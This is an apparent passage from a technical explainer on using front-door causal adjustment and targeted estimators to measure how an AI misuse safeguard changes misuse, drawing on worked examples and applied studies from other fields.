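Because the example is invented, we can calculate the true answer and compare it with the formula's. With the safeguard on every request, harmful users would commit misuse in 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% of cases and the others in 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%, for an average of 15.6%. Without it, the rates would be 42% and 8.4%, for an average of 25.2%. The front-door formula gives exactly these averages, using a log that doesn't record who meant harm.

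The benefit is larger among users exposed to the safeguard. Without it, their misuse rate would have been 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 8.4% = 35.28%. The observed rate was 21.84%, so the ATT is a fall of 13.44 points. Even with no safeguard, the misuse rate would have been 20.16 points higher among exposed users than among unexposed ones. Adding that gap to the ATT gives −13.44 + 20.16 = 6.72 points, which is the misleading rise in the raw comparison.

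### Why a developer might use its logs this way

The method's most attractive feature is that intent can stay unmeasured, however strongly it affects exposure and misuse. In the example, harmful users were four times as likely to meet the check and five times as likely to commit misuse after getting an answer. The analyst did not need to know either ratio, or how many users were harmful. An uplift model also requires a guess about how long attackers will persist, but this method does not. If blocked users reworded their requests until they succeeded, the estimate would already reflect their persistence, provided the log's measure of misuse captured it.

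An analyst who cannot record U can record a suitable M instead. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated datasets that hold the true effect fixed and change only which extra variable the analyst can see. The analyst can recover the effect by back-door adjustment if that variable is the confounder, or by front-door adjustment if it is a mediator. The simulations are built so that the mediator carries the whole effect and the confounder does not directly affect the mediator, but a developer has no guarantee that either condition holds in practice.

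Front-door adjustment also does not require the developer to run an experiment. Large experiments are possible, and *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials of 100,000 users each on the social platform Nextdoor. Making offensive posts less visible had no significant effect on how much people visited, read or posted, including how much offensive content they created. This is a good reason to measure what users do after a safeguard acts instead of assuming it. But a comparable trial of a misuse safeguard would mean withdrawing it from some users, whereas front-door adjustment uses existing differences in exposure. Front-door adjustment can also assess a safeguard for a past period if the developer kept complete logs.

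*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) makes a related case for using data that companies routinely collect. Its method relies on randomness in what an algorithm shows each user and needs a record of what else the algorithm could have shown. Front-door adjustment needs neither that record nor a known source of randomness, but it requires stronger assumptions about the mediator.

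Estimating the links separately can also help a developer see why a safeguard has little effect on misuse. If exposure hardly changes how often the system withholds responses, the developer can look for a better classifier or a lower threshold. If withholding is common but hardly changes misuse, perhaps because users get the same help elsewhere, blocking more requests will not do much. In the constructed example, withholding cuts misuse among exposed requests by 33.6 percentage points, from 42% to 8.4%. Raising the share of withheld responses in that group from 60% to 80%, still regardless of intent, would therefore lower its misuse rate by another 0.2 × 33.6 ≈ 6.7 points.

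Finally, the developer's own software produces the intermediate event, M, when it withholds or releases a response. This usually happens before the harm occurs, and the software can record the outcome along with the text and classifier score behind it. Medical researchers would have to examine people's lungs to measure tar, and would know far less about its causes than the developer knows about the causes of M. Ambiguous refusal codes and deleted chats weaken this advantage, but a developer can fix much of that with better logging.

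*The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) provides a published precedent for a mediator that software controls. It studies whether agreeing to share an Uber or Lyft ride affects how much passengers tip. Passengers choose whether to agree, but an algorithm then determines whether they actually share the ride, so the mediator varies in a way that passengers did not choose. A safeguard's software also makes the final decision, but it bases that decision on what the user wrote. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) reports a common criticism that the hidden causes that confound treatment and outcome usually affect real mediators too. The "regardless of intent" condition in the constructed example is therefore the hardest part to reproduce in a real safeguard.

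## Estimating the front-door effect with targeted methods

The constructed log had four cells, so the analyst could read every rate in the front-door formula from a table. A real log also contains details such as account age, product and the text of the first message, and few requests match on all of them. The analyst therefore has to predict the rates with models, and the models' errors carry over to the estimated effect. Targeted methods remove most of this error from the estimate, even if individual predictions stay wrong.

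The formula needs three models:

- the outcome model, μ(m, a, x), which gives the misuse rate at mediator value m, exposure a and covariates x
- the mediator model, f(m | a, x), which gives the probability of mediator value m
- the exposure model, π(a | x), which gives the probability of exposure a

Statisticians call these nuisance functions, because the analyst has to estimate them but wants only the effect. In this notation, the front-door formula for E[Y | do(a)] is

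ψ(a) = Σₓ P(x) Σₘ f(m | a, x) Σₐ′ μ(m, a′, x) π(a′ | x)

and the ATE is ψ(1) − ψ(0).

### Why plugging in predictions leaves bias

The simplest estimator fits the three models and puts their predictions into the formula. This plug-in estimator works well if the analyst knows the right form for each model, which is unlikely when the covariates include free text. Flexible machine-learning methods can learn the form from the data, but analysts tune them to predict individual outcomes, which usually makes the predictions too smooth for estimating the effect. If a small group of accounts has an unusually high misuse rate, the fitted rate for that group tends to be closer to the average. This error has the same direction for every account in the group, so averaging over them does not cancel it.

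A bigger log reduces this bias, but often more slowly than it reduces sampling noise. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of requests, while the errors of flexible models usually shrink at a slower rate. Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, point out that estimators built directly on such models typically converge at that slower rate too. In a large enough log, the bias can exceed the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval then misses the true effect far more than 5% of the time.

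### The influence function and the one-step correction

An influence function measures how much each request moves the estimate. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017) derived the efficient influence function for the front-door formula in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, which studies an indirect effect given by the same formula. The variance of this function is the lowest that a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without assuming a particular form for the models.

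The function uses three averages of the models:

- ξ(m, x) = Σₐ′ μ(m, a′, x) π(a′ | x), the misuse rate if every request with covariates x had mediator value m
- η(a′, x) = Σₘ μ(m, a′, x) f(m | a, x), the misuse rate among requests that really had exposure a′ if withholding followed exposure a
- θ(x) = Σₘ f(m | a, x) ξ(m, x), the misuse rate if every request with covariates x had exposure a

For a request with recorded values X, A, M and Y, the influence function is the sum of four parts:

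- **Outcome:** [f(M | a, X) / f(M | A, X)] · [Y − μ(M, A, X)]. This is the outcome model's error on the request. It gets more weight if the recorded mediator value is more common under exposure a than under the request's own exposure.
- **Mediator:** [1(A = a) / π(a | X)] · [ξ(M, X) − θ(X)]. This part is zero unless the request had exposure a. It compares the misuse rate implied by what happened to the request with the rate that the mediator model led the analyst to expect. Requests count for more where exposure a is rare.
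- **Exposure:** η(A, X) − θ(X). This is the change in predicted misuse from learning which exposure the request really had.
- **Covariates:** θ(X) − ψ(a). This is the gap between the predicted rate for similar requests and the rate for all requests.

Each part averages zero when the models are correct. Otherwise, the average of the whole function is roughly the negative of the plug-in estimate's bias, so the one-step estimator of Fulcher and colleagues adds that average to the plug-in estimate.

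The constructed log, where the true effect was a fall of 9.6 percentage points, illustrates how well this can work. Suppose the outcome model predicts misuse after 36% of exposed, answered requests, when the rate in the log is 42%. Or suppose the mediator model predicts that the system withholds 50% of responses to exposed requests, when it withholds 60%. Nobody would make these errors with four cells, but they imitate the errors that models make with many covariates.

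| Errors in the models | Plug-in effect (points) | One-step effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| Outcome model only | −8.4 | −9.6 |
| Mediator model only | −7.2 | −9.6 |
| Both | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Both, half as large | −7.9 | −9.5 |

The correction removes either error completely when the other models are right, a property called double robustness. As the log grows, the one-step estimate approaches the right value if the mediator model is correct, or if the outcome and exposure models both are. When both errors are present, the remaining error is proportional to their product. Halving both therefore cuts it from 0.48 points to 0.13, whereas the plug-in estimate's error falls only from 3.3 to 1.7.

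Fulcher and colleagues tested double robustness on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each. When they left important terms out of the outcome and exposure models, the 95% intervals of a conventional plug-in estimator contained the true value 23% of the time, against 94% for the one-step estimator. When they misspecified the mediator model instead, the figures were 12% and 95%. With every model correct, the one-step estimator's variance was slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.50 for the plug-in.

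The standard error of the estimated effect is the standard deviation of the influence function's values divided by √n. In the constructed log, with one request per user and correct models, it is 0.37 points, so the 95% interval runs from −10.3 to −8.9.

None of this protects against a failed causal assumption. Fulcher and colleagues stress that double robustness does not remove concerns about hidden causes of the mediator. Double robustness concerns how well the models describe the log, and even a perfect description can give the wrong effect. If intent influenced which responses the system withheld, a log a thousand times as large would shrink the interval to about ±0.02 points around the wrong number. The analyst would need further information, such as the proxies for hidden causes that Guo, Wen and Shpitser use.

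### Targeted minimum loss-based estimation

One-step estimates can fall outside the possible range. If one account in a thousand commits misuse, a modest negative correction can make the estimated misuse rate negative. A targeted minimum loss-based estimator (TMLE) avoids this by adjusting the models until the average of the influence function is nearly zero. The analyst then puts the adjusted predictions into the original formula, without adding a correction.

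Guo, Benkeser and Nabi give the following procedure for a mediator with two values, such as answered or withheld. The analyst runs it once for a = 1 and once for a = 0.

1. Fit initial versions of the outcome, mediator and exposure models, with any suitable method.
2. Update the exposure model with a logistic regression of A. The regression starts from the model's current predictions and adds one covariate, η(1, X) − η(0, X), with no intercept. The fitted coefficient determines how far the predictions move.
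3. Update the mediator model in the same way, using only requests with exposure a. The added covariate is [ξ(1, X) − ξ(0, X)] / π(a | X).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates are stable. The repetition is necessary because each update changes the covariate used in the other.
5. Update the outcome model by adding a constant to all its predictions. The constant is the weighted mean of Y − μ(M, A, X), with weights f(M | a, X) / f(M | A, X).
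6. Put the updated models into the formula and average over the covariates in the log.

For a binary outcome, a logistic version of step 5 keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. A shortcut avoids the repetition by averaging over the exposures recorded in the log instead of using the exposure model's predictions in the final formula.

Suppose again that the outcome model predicts 36% instead of 42% in one cell of the constructed log and the other models are correct. Steps 2 to 4 change nothing. Step 5 adds 1.2 points to every predicted misuse rate when a = 1 and 2.4 points when a = 0. The plug-in estimates rise from 14.4% to 15.6% and from 22.8% to 25.2%, which are the true values. The prediction for the faulty cell is still wrong, at 37.2% or 38.4%, and the predictions for the other three cells are now slightly wrong too. Because the update corrects one average and can make individual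 predictions worse, an analyst should not use the updated model to decide which users are dangerous.

Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, use a different method to keep the estimate within range. The exposed group's misuse rate under exposure is observed, so they predict only the unexposed group's. In the constructed log, 21.84% of exposed requests led to misuse. If the unexposed requests had been exposed, their rate would have been 0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 3.6% = 9.36%. The two groups are equally large, so the average is again 15.6%. The estimator predicts the missing rate with a series of weighted regressions whose predictions stay within the outcome's range. It is robust to three patterns of misspecification, while the one-step estimator of Fulcher and colleagues is robust to two. However, unlike that estimator,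 it needs more than a correct mediator model, so neither is always safer.

### Several mediating events at once

A safeguard may act through more than one event. The extra check might withhold one response, delay another and show a warning, and M must then record all three. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many to estimate the probability of each for every kind of request. Estimation is even harder if M includes a continuous classifier score.

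Guo and colleagues avoid estimating these probabilities. To obtain θ(x), the analyst computes ξ(M, X) for each request and regresses the result on X among requests with exposure a. Similar regressions give η. The ratio in the outcome part can also come from ordinary classification models, through Bayes' theorem:

f(M | a, X) / f(M | A, X) = [λ(a | X, M) / λ(A | X, M)] · [π(A | X) / π(a | X)]

Here λ(a | X, M) is the probability that a request had exposure a, given its covariates and everything recorded in M. In the constructed log, two thirds of answered requests were unexposed and one third exposed. For an exposed, answered request and a = 0, the ratio is therefore 2, the same as dividing the 80% answering rate by the 40% rate.

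The regressions make it practical to record many mediating events, but they still need overlap. If only the extra check can display a certain warning, λ equals 1 whenever the warning appears, and overlap fails. Even when overlap doesn't fail outright, a classifier that nearly always predicts correctly from M whether a request was exposed suggests that overlap is weak.

This version is somewhat less robust, because the estimate is consistent only if the exposure model or the outcome model is correct, however good the other regressions are. *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables* (Guo and Nabi, 2024) extends the same approach to a wider class of causal graphs and provides software for it.

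### The effect on the exposed

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) has its own, simpler estimator because the analyst only has to estimate what the misuse rate among exposed requests would have been without the safeguard.

Guo and colleagues first fit the outcome model, μ(M, 1, X), to exposed requests. They then apply it to unexposed requests, using their observed mediator values, and regress the predictions on X. The result, κ(X), is the predicted misuse rate for exposed users if the system had withheld responses as rarely as it did without the safeguard. In the constructed log, κ(X) is the 35.28% found earlier. The ATT is the observed misuse rate among exposed requests minus the average of κ(X) over those requests.

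The targeted version requires two updates, each of which adds a constant and is done only once. One corrects the outcome model among exposed requests, with more weight on mediator values that are typical without the safeguard. The other corrects κ among unexposed requests, with more weight on those that resemble exposed ones. The estimator also uses fewer regressions than its counterpart for the ATE, so there are fewer chances for error.

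### How accurate the models have to be

For the TMLE with a mediator model, Guo and colleagues show that the error left after targeting is at most a constant times

‖f̂ − f‖ · ‖μ̂ − μ‖ + ‖f̂ − f‖ · ‖π̂ − π‖

where the hats mark fitted models and ‖ · ‖ is a model's typical error (the root mean square). Each product has to shrink faster than 1/√n for the usual confidence intervals to be valid in large samples. With a million requests, 1/√n is 0.001. If we ignore the constant, two models with typical errors of 0.03 would just about meet that standard, since their product is 0.0009. A plug-in estimator would need errors well below 0.001 in each model.

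Fulcher and colleagues had required every model to converge faster than n^(−1/4), and were unsure what would happen if one did not. The product condition is weaker, because a very accurate mediator model can make up for slow convergence in the other two models.

Fulcher and colleagues observe that researchers typically know or control how a recommender system assigns the mediator. A developer who knows its own blocking rules may likewise be able to calculate f instead of learning it from data. But if exposure and the recorded covariates fully determine whether the system withholds a response, f is always 0 or 1 and overlap fails. The method needs variation in withholding that these variables don't explain and that intent doesn't cause.

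Flexible models can also overfit. A model that has nearly memorized the log leaves residuals close to zero, so the analyst can no longer detect its errors from the influence function. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the log into perhaps five or ten parts, called folds, fits the models on all but one, and uses them to make predictions for the fold left out. This is repeated until every request has predictions from models fitted without it. In a cross-fitted TMLE, the folds have separate initial models but share update coefficients.

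Guo and colleagues compared simple models that omitted important interactions with Super Learner, which combines several learning methods. With a continuous mediator and 500 observations, the 95% intervals from the misspecified models contained the true effect about 86% of the time. With 2,000 observations, this fell to 60% because the intervals had narrowed around a biased estimate. Coverage was 92% with Super Learner when the mediator ratio was estimated through Bayes' theorem. Cross-fitting added little here and could make the estimates worse in small samples. With a binary mediator and 500 observations, it raised the one-step estimator's standard deviation from 0.048 to 0.183, but the TMLE's only from 0.050 to 0.071.

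### Performance when overlap is weak

Developers tend to apply extra checks to nearly all the accounts they distrust and hardly any of the rest. Both the one-step estimator and the TMLE divide by the probability of exposure, so the few requests that go against this pattern can dominate the estimate.

Guo and colleagues simulated this situation by letting the probability of exposure range from 0.1% to 99.9%, depending on a covariate. They generated 1,000 datasets for each sample size. The table shows the results for a binary mediator.

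| Observations | Estimator | Standard deviation | Coverage of 95% interval | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | TMLE | 0.078 | 91.2% | 0.317 |
| 500 | One-step | 0.418 | 95.4% | 0.854 |
| 2,000 | TMLE | 0.039 | 94.1% | 0.175 |
| 2,000 | One-step | 0.114 | 96.2% | 0.318 |

Both estimators had almost no bias, but with 500 observations the one-step estimates varied more than five times as much as the TMLE's. The TMLE's intervals were slightly too narrow, but this problem largely disappeared with 2,000 observations. The TMLE looks like the better choice for evaluating a safeguard, if the analyst treats its intervals with some caution when the effective sample is small. A log of a million requests can have a small effective sample if misuse is rare and only a few hundred distrusted accounts escaped the check.

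The gap between the TMLE and the one-step estimator was wider with two continuous mediators. With 500 observations and direct estimation of the mediator ratio, the standard deviation was 0.61 for the TMLE and 5.10 for the one-step estimator. When the ratio was computed using Bayes' theorem, the standard deviations were 0.50 and 1.45, respectively. The TMLE that uses Bayes' theorem is a good starting point for an analyst with several mediating events.

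### Repeated exposure

So far, each unit has encountered the safeguard at most once, but accounts return, and one week's blocked requests can affect whether the extra check applies the next week. Breum and colleagues provide a one-step estimator and a TMLE for exposures and mediators that change over time. Earlier researchers had derived the formula but offered only a plug-in estimator.

In this setting, exposure in a given week may depend on intent and on everything recorded earlier. Exposure must affect the final outcome only through mediators recorded in that week or later. Intent must not directly affect any week's mediator given the recorded history. The estimators compare, for example, an account that is always exposed with one that never is.

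Overlap becomes much harder to achieve because the weights multiply across periods. If the mediator ratio is 2 in each of ten weeks, the last week's outcome gets a weight of 1,024. A developer would probably have to study a few long periods instead of many short ones.

Breum and colleagues tested the TMLE and the one-step estimator on simulated data with two periods. Both were nearly unbiased when some of the models were wrong, but not when all were. The TMLE had the lower mean squared error. They also analysed a trial in which 640 infants were assigned to eat or avoid peanuts, but not all complied. The mediators were antibody levels measured at three visits. Eating peanuts throughout lowered the risk of peanut allergy at age five by an estimated 7.8 percentage points with the TMLE and 8.1 with the one-step estimator. The similar results suggest that the choice of estimator mattered little,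 but both estimates depend on the assumption that eating peanuts affects allergy risk only through the measured antibody levels.

### Effects that differ between users

An average effect can hide large differences between accounts. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (Jung, 2025) gives two ways to estimate the front-door effect for each combination of covariates when the mediator is binary.

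The FD-DR-Learner calculates each request's one-step contribution with and without the safeguard, then regresses the difference on the covariates. The FD-R-Learner estimates the effect of exposure on withholding and the effect of withholding on misuse, both as functions of the covariates, then multiplies them. It avoids the mediator ratio. In Jung's simulations, it remained stable under weak overlap, while the FD-DR-Learner became noticeably more variable. An analyst could also use its two effect estimates to see which link is weak for each kind of account.

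These methods can compare new accounts with old ones, or one product with another, but not harmful users with harmless ones, because intent is not among the covariates.

Jung applied both to US seat-belt laws, with belt use as the mediator, and estimated that the laws reduced deaths for over 95% of the units studied. The theory assumes independent observations, but everyone in the same state and year lived under the same law, and usage logs have a similar dependence problem.

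### Many requests from one user

One user may send hundreds of requests with the same purpose. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* (2026) deals with this problem in Congolese health data, where each health zone contributes up to eleven rounds. It first adds up the influence values within each zone. With users in place of zones, the standard error is

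SE = (1/n) · √{ [G / (G − 1)] · Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} φᵢ)² }

where G is the number of users and φᵢ is the influence value of request i. Suppose the 10,000 requests in the constructed log came from 500 users with 20 requests each, and the influence values of one user's requests had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large. The standard error would rise from 0.37 to 0.95 points, and the interval would run from −11.5 to −7.7.

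Sources disagree about whether cross-fitting must also keep each user's requests in the same fold. *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* assigns whole zones to folds, and *Cross-Fitted Survey-Weighted TMLE with Design-Based Variance for Causal Machine Learning* (2026) does the same with survey clusters, so each cluster's predictions come from models fitted without its data. *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) argues that ignoring clusters when splitting the data makes little difference in large samples, and cites simulations in which ignoring them did as well or better. Its argument concerns the folds and does not justify the smaller standard error. Keeping users together seems safer for text logs because it prevents a flexible model from recognizing a user by their writing style and has almost no downside.

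The developer must also decide whether to average over requests or users. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (Ham, Cheng and Li, 2026) defines a separate effect for each. If a few automated accounts send most of the requests, the average over requests mainly describes those accounts. A safeguard could then reduce misuse per request without changing how many people commit it.

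Ham and colleagues also allow one person's mediator to affect the outcomes of others in the same cluster. Their methods require random assignment of whole clusters, so a developer could not apply them directly to a front-door analysis. But similar spillover occurs when withholding a response on one of a person's accounts leads to misuse on another, so linked accounts belong in one cluster.

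## What front-door studies in other fields have shown

Front-door adjustment is useful only where a mediator meets the front-door conditions, and better estimators don't help if the mediator fails them. Researchers have published only a handful of applications to real data. In some, a computer or a written rule determines the mediator. In others, it depends on the people under study or on the professionals treating them.

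| Setting | Exposure | Mediator | Outcome | What decides the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing in Chicago | Agreeing to share a ride | Actually sharing it | Tipping | A matching algorithm |
| Local elections in Tokyo | Number of candidates | Pages in the official pamphlet | Chance of winning, by page | A local ordinance |
| Job training in the US | Signing up | Turning up | Earnings | The trainee |
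| Early voting in Florida | Availability of early voting | Voting early | Turnout | The voter |
| Stroke care in Berlin | Treatment by a mobile stroke unit | Time to clot-dissolving treatment | Disability after three months | Medical staff, within a protocol |

### When an algorithm or a rule decides

Many Uber and Lyft drivers believe that shared rides lead to lower tips. Bellemare and colleagues examined this belief using 95.7 million rides taken in Chicago in 2019. Passengers tipped on 20.4% of ordinary rides and 8.7% of rides they had agreed to share. Frugal people may both choose the cheaper service and tip less, and the data do not record frugality.

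The mediator is whether the app found a second passenger, which it did for 70% of passengers who agreed to share. According to Uber's terms of use, matching depends on the time of day, the number of requests and the supply of drivers. Bellemare and colleagues therefore compared rides between the same two areas in the same two-hour slot, held the fare constant, and treated the remaining variation in matching as random. Agreeing to share raised the chance of sharing by 67.7 percentage points, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points. The product, −0.78 points, is the front-door estimate, while a regression of tipping on agreement with the same controls gave −6.28 points. Because passengers who do not agree to share never share, the front-door estimate is an effect on the exposed (ATT).

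The matching algorithm makes sharing an unusually credible mediator, but the assumption of complete mediation is less certain. Only 0.78 of the 6.28 points come through sharing. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the other 5.50 to the kind of passenger who agrees to share, but that figure would also include any direct effect of agreeing, and the data cannot separate the two.

The fare is the most obvious direct route, since Americans usually tip a percentage of it. In one passage, Bellemare and colleagues write that anyone who agrees gets the lower fare, but in another they write that it depends on a match. They control for the fare paid, even though it depends on the passenger's choice. They accept that this could cause bias but argue that the bias is very small, and leaving the fare out did not change their overall conclusion. In a 2021 draft, they wrote that the assumptions "plausibly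 hold". The 2024 version omits "plausibly", but the earlier wording seems the better description.

In *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior*, Haruhara (2026) studied the candidate pamphlets that Tokyo households receive before municipal elections. A lottery decides which page each candidate appears on, and candidates on the front page win about 4 percentage points more often than those on inner pages. Haruhara investigated whether this advantage grows when more candidates stand. A direct comparison could mislead, because an election that attracts unusual interest may draw more candidates and also make voters read more carefully. Haruhara therefore used the number of pages as the mediator. An ordinance sets it according to the number of candidates, so public interest can affect it only through that number. In Ota City, for example, 13 to 24 candidates fill two pages, and every further 24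 add another two. Across 165 elections, each extra candidate increased the front-page advantage by 0.32 percentage points through the number of pages. Haruhara acknowledges that the number of candidates probably matters in other ways, which this estimate leaves out.

The ordinance keeps public interest from directly affecting the mediator but creates a problem with overlap. Within one municipality, the number of candidates determines the number of pages, so Haruhara cannot compare elections with the same number of candidates but different pamphlet lengths. The estimate relies instead on a linear model, which assumes that an extra candidate's effect, other than through pages, is the same in every municipality. A safeguard that withheld responses by a fixed rule would create the same problem.

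### When the people under study decide

In *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, Glynn and Kashin studied a US job training programme that researchers had also evaluated with a randomized trial, which allows a rare check of front-door estimates against an experiment. The exposure was signing up, the mediator was turning up, and the outcome was earnings 18 months later. Nobody could receive the training without signing up, so estimating the average effect on people who signed up (the ATT) requires data only on them. The estimate multiplies the share who turned up, about 57% of the men, by the difference in earnings between those who turned up and those who did not.

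Glynn and Kashin thought this mediator was confounded because they expected people who turned up to be more diligent, and therefore likely to earn more even without training. If diligence were worth $1,000, the estimate would be about $570 too high (0.57 × 1,000). The actual estimate seemed somewhat high but was within the experiment's 95% confidence interval. With every set of covariates they tried, front-door estimates for men who were or had been married were closer to the experimental result than estimates from regressions that compared participants with eligible people who had not signed up.

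They then subtracted the earnings gap that already existed between the two groups before the training. This correction, the "difference-in-differences" in the paper's title, brought the estimate for all men slightly closer to the experiment's estimate. The correction assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without training.

Front-door adjustment without a correction failed badly in a study of early in-person voting in Florida. Glynn and Kashin estimated how the availability of early voting in 2008 affected turnout among people who had voted early in 2006, with voting early again as the mediator. Everyone who voted early in 2008 turned out by definition, while the comparison group included people who did not vote at all. Glynn and Kashin called the resulting estimates "implausibly large". They then subtracted a rescaled estimate for people who had voted absentee or on election day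 in 2006, whose turnout probably depended little on early voting, and obtained small positive effects.

Complete mediation fails here too, because early voting can affect turnout among people who never vote early. It can encourage them to vote by shortening queues on election day, but it may also lead campaigns to do less to mobilize voters that day. Glynn and Kashin had to assume that such effects cancelled out in the corrected estimate.

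People chose the mediator for themselves in both cases, yet one estimate was close to the truth and the other was absurd. Without the experiment, readers would have had little reason to trust the job-training estimate beyond its plausible size and its similarity to the corrected version.

Guo and colleagues also applied their estimators to a Finnish cohort to study how early academic performance affects later income. Much of what happens between school and a career, such as further education or choice of occupation, depends on ambition and family circumstances. These may also affect school performance and income, so an unconfounded mediator would be hard to find here too.

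### When medical staff decide

A mobile stroke unit is an ambulance that can start treating a stroke before the patient reaches hospital. Piccininni, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Mobile Stroke Unit Care on Functional Outcomes*, studied 768 patients in Berlin for whom a unit had been dispatched. The unit treated 588 of them, and the other 180 received only conventional care after its dispatch was cancelled. The data did not show how staff decided whether to wait for the unit.

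Without adjustment, patients treated by the unit had worse outcomes three months later, with an odds ratio of 1.7 for greater disability. Piccininni and colleagues used the time from dispatch to thrombolysis (clot-dissolving treatment) as the mediator and estimated a front-door odds ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.96), which favours the unit. The same reversal occurred in the constructed safeguard example.

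The main reason to trust the mediator is that emergency stroke care follows a highly standardized protocol. If staff treat similar patients the same way, hidden differences between patients should have little influence on treatment time after adjustment for blood pressure and stroke severity. But the protocol still leaves staff some discretion. Doctors may treat patients with clear symptoms sooner, and those patients may have a different outlook anyway. The unit might also help in ways other than saving time, such as by its staff choosing a more suitable hospital. Unlike the job-training estimate, this one has no experimental result to confirm it.

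Guo and colleagues reanalysed the same patients with their targeted estimators, using exact treatment times and flexible models where Piccininni and colleagues had used broad time categories and a parametric model. On a disability scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), their TMLE estimated the unit's effect as −0.074 points (95% interval −0.464 to 0.315). The two analyses predict nearly the same outcomes if the unit treated everyone, with 29% or 30% of patients free of symptoms and 9% dead. But only the original analysis ruled out no effect, and much of its apparent certainty may come from its model.

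### Sceptics and their critics

The job-training and Florida studies support Cox and Wermuth's 1995 doubts about finding a mediator that the hidden cause does not affect. Imbens, another early critic, returned to Pearl's smoking example in a 2020 review for economists. Bellemare and colleagues report one objection to the example, that smoking might cause cancer other than through tar.

Sceptics also point out that convincing applications are scarce. According to Bellemare and colleagues, the only earlier published applications in social science were by Glynn and Kashin, who said that the assumptions did not hold. The assumptions may also fail when the mediator is biological. In the peanut-allergy analysis described earlier, Breum and colleagues note that peanut exposure at home could affect both a child's antibodies and the risk of allergy.

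Unfamiliarity may explain some of this scarcity. Thoemmes and Kim (2023), in *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, point out that psychologists hardly know the method, although it is a simple variation on the mediation models they regularly use. Bellemare and colleagues wrote their paper partly because economists lacked an explanation of it in terms of linear regression.

Glynn and Kashin (2018) argue in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* that front-door adjustment can be useful even when its assumptions fail, because the alternatives can be worse. The job-training results support this argument.

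Thoemmes and Kim compared the bias of the front-door estimate with that of a simple regression in linear models, for a wide range of direct effects and hidden causes. The front-door estimate did at least as well in only 27% of cases, partly because a strong link between exposure and mediator can amplify the bias from hidden causes. They weighted extreme and mild violations equally, so 27% does not indicate how often the method would do better in practice. Still, their results show that front-door adjustment is not a safe fallback when an analyst doubts all of its conditions.

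The most persuasive reply is to look for settings where the conditions are likely to hold. Bellemare and colleagues recommend cases where people choose the exposure but whether it takes effect is close to random. They suggest apps that match users, background checks that sometimes wrongly report or miss a criminal record, and medical screening with similar errors. Haruhara argues that fixed institutional rules can also provide suitable mediators.

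### Mechanical mediators in safeguards

Like a background check, a safeguard's classifier produces false alarms and misses, but its errors are probably not random. An attacker may word a request so that the classifier misses it, while a security engineer doing legitimate work may use terms that trigger it. In both cases, the user's purpose affects both the error and the chance of misuse.

The ride-matching algorithm avoids this problem because it pairs passengers by route, regardless of how generous the first passenger is. A mediator is most believable when it is determined by a mechanical process unrelated to the person's motives.

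A closer parallel would be a hypothetical system that holds each response for an extra check and withholds it if the check does not finish in time. If only server load caused delays, a developer could compare requests made in the same region and hour, much as Bellemare and colleagues compared rides. Long requests might take longer to check, so the developer would also need to adjust for length. The estimate would apply to timeouts but not necessarily to refusals, since a user who sees a timeout may try again. But the developer could look up what information its system uses, whereas Bellemare and colleagues had to rely on Uber's terms of use.

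## Using random variation in whether the safeguard acts

If chance decides whether a safeguard acts, the people it stops and the people it lets through have the same mix of intentions on average. A developer can then estimate the safeguard's effect by comparing what the two groups do next. This comparison doesn't require the safeguard to work through a single logged event, or that event to be unaffected by intent. Usage logs already contain some of this randomness, because language models produce their answers partly by chance. Developers can also create it, for example by leaving a safeguard off for a random group of users.

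### Refusals that happen by chance

A language model picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. In *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), Kireyev (2026) used this randomness to estimate whether refusals make people stop using a chatbot.

The conversations come from two research datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from a demonstration site where visitors chose among models, and WildChat from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev studied 15 models, some in more than one pool of conversations, which gave 19 model-and-dataset cells. The treatment is a refusal in the model's first response, which corresponds to M (a withheld response) in the safeguard notation, not to exposure A. The outcome is whether the user sends another message.

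One prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo for a television episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin. The same prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and answered once. Most prompts have no exact duplicates, so Kireyev also compared similar prompts.

Matching pairs each refused conversation with an answered one. A loose version, which requires only similar scores from a moderation classifier, paired a request for code to "destroy world" with a medical exam question. A stricter version also requires similar embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.

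The main estimates come from a doubly robust estimator, which uses every conversation with a moderation score above 0.01. It needs e(X), the predicted probability of a refusal, and m₀(X), the predicted probability that the user continues after an answer. Each conversation contributes

[M − (1 − M) · e(X) / (1 − e(X))] · [Y − m₀(X)] / P(M = 1)

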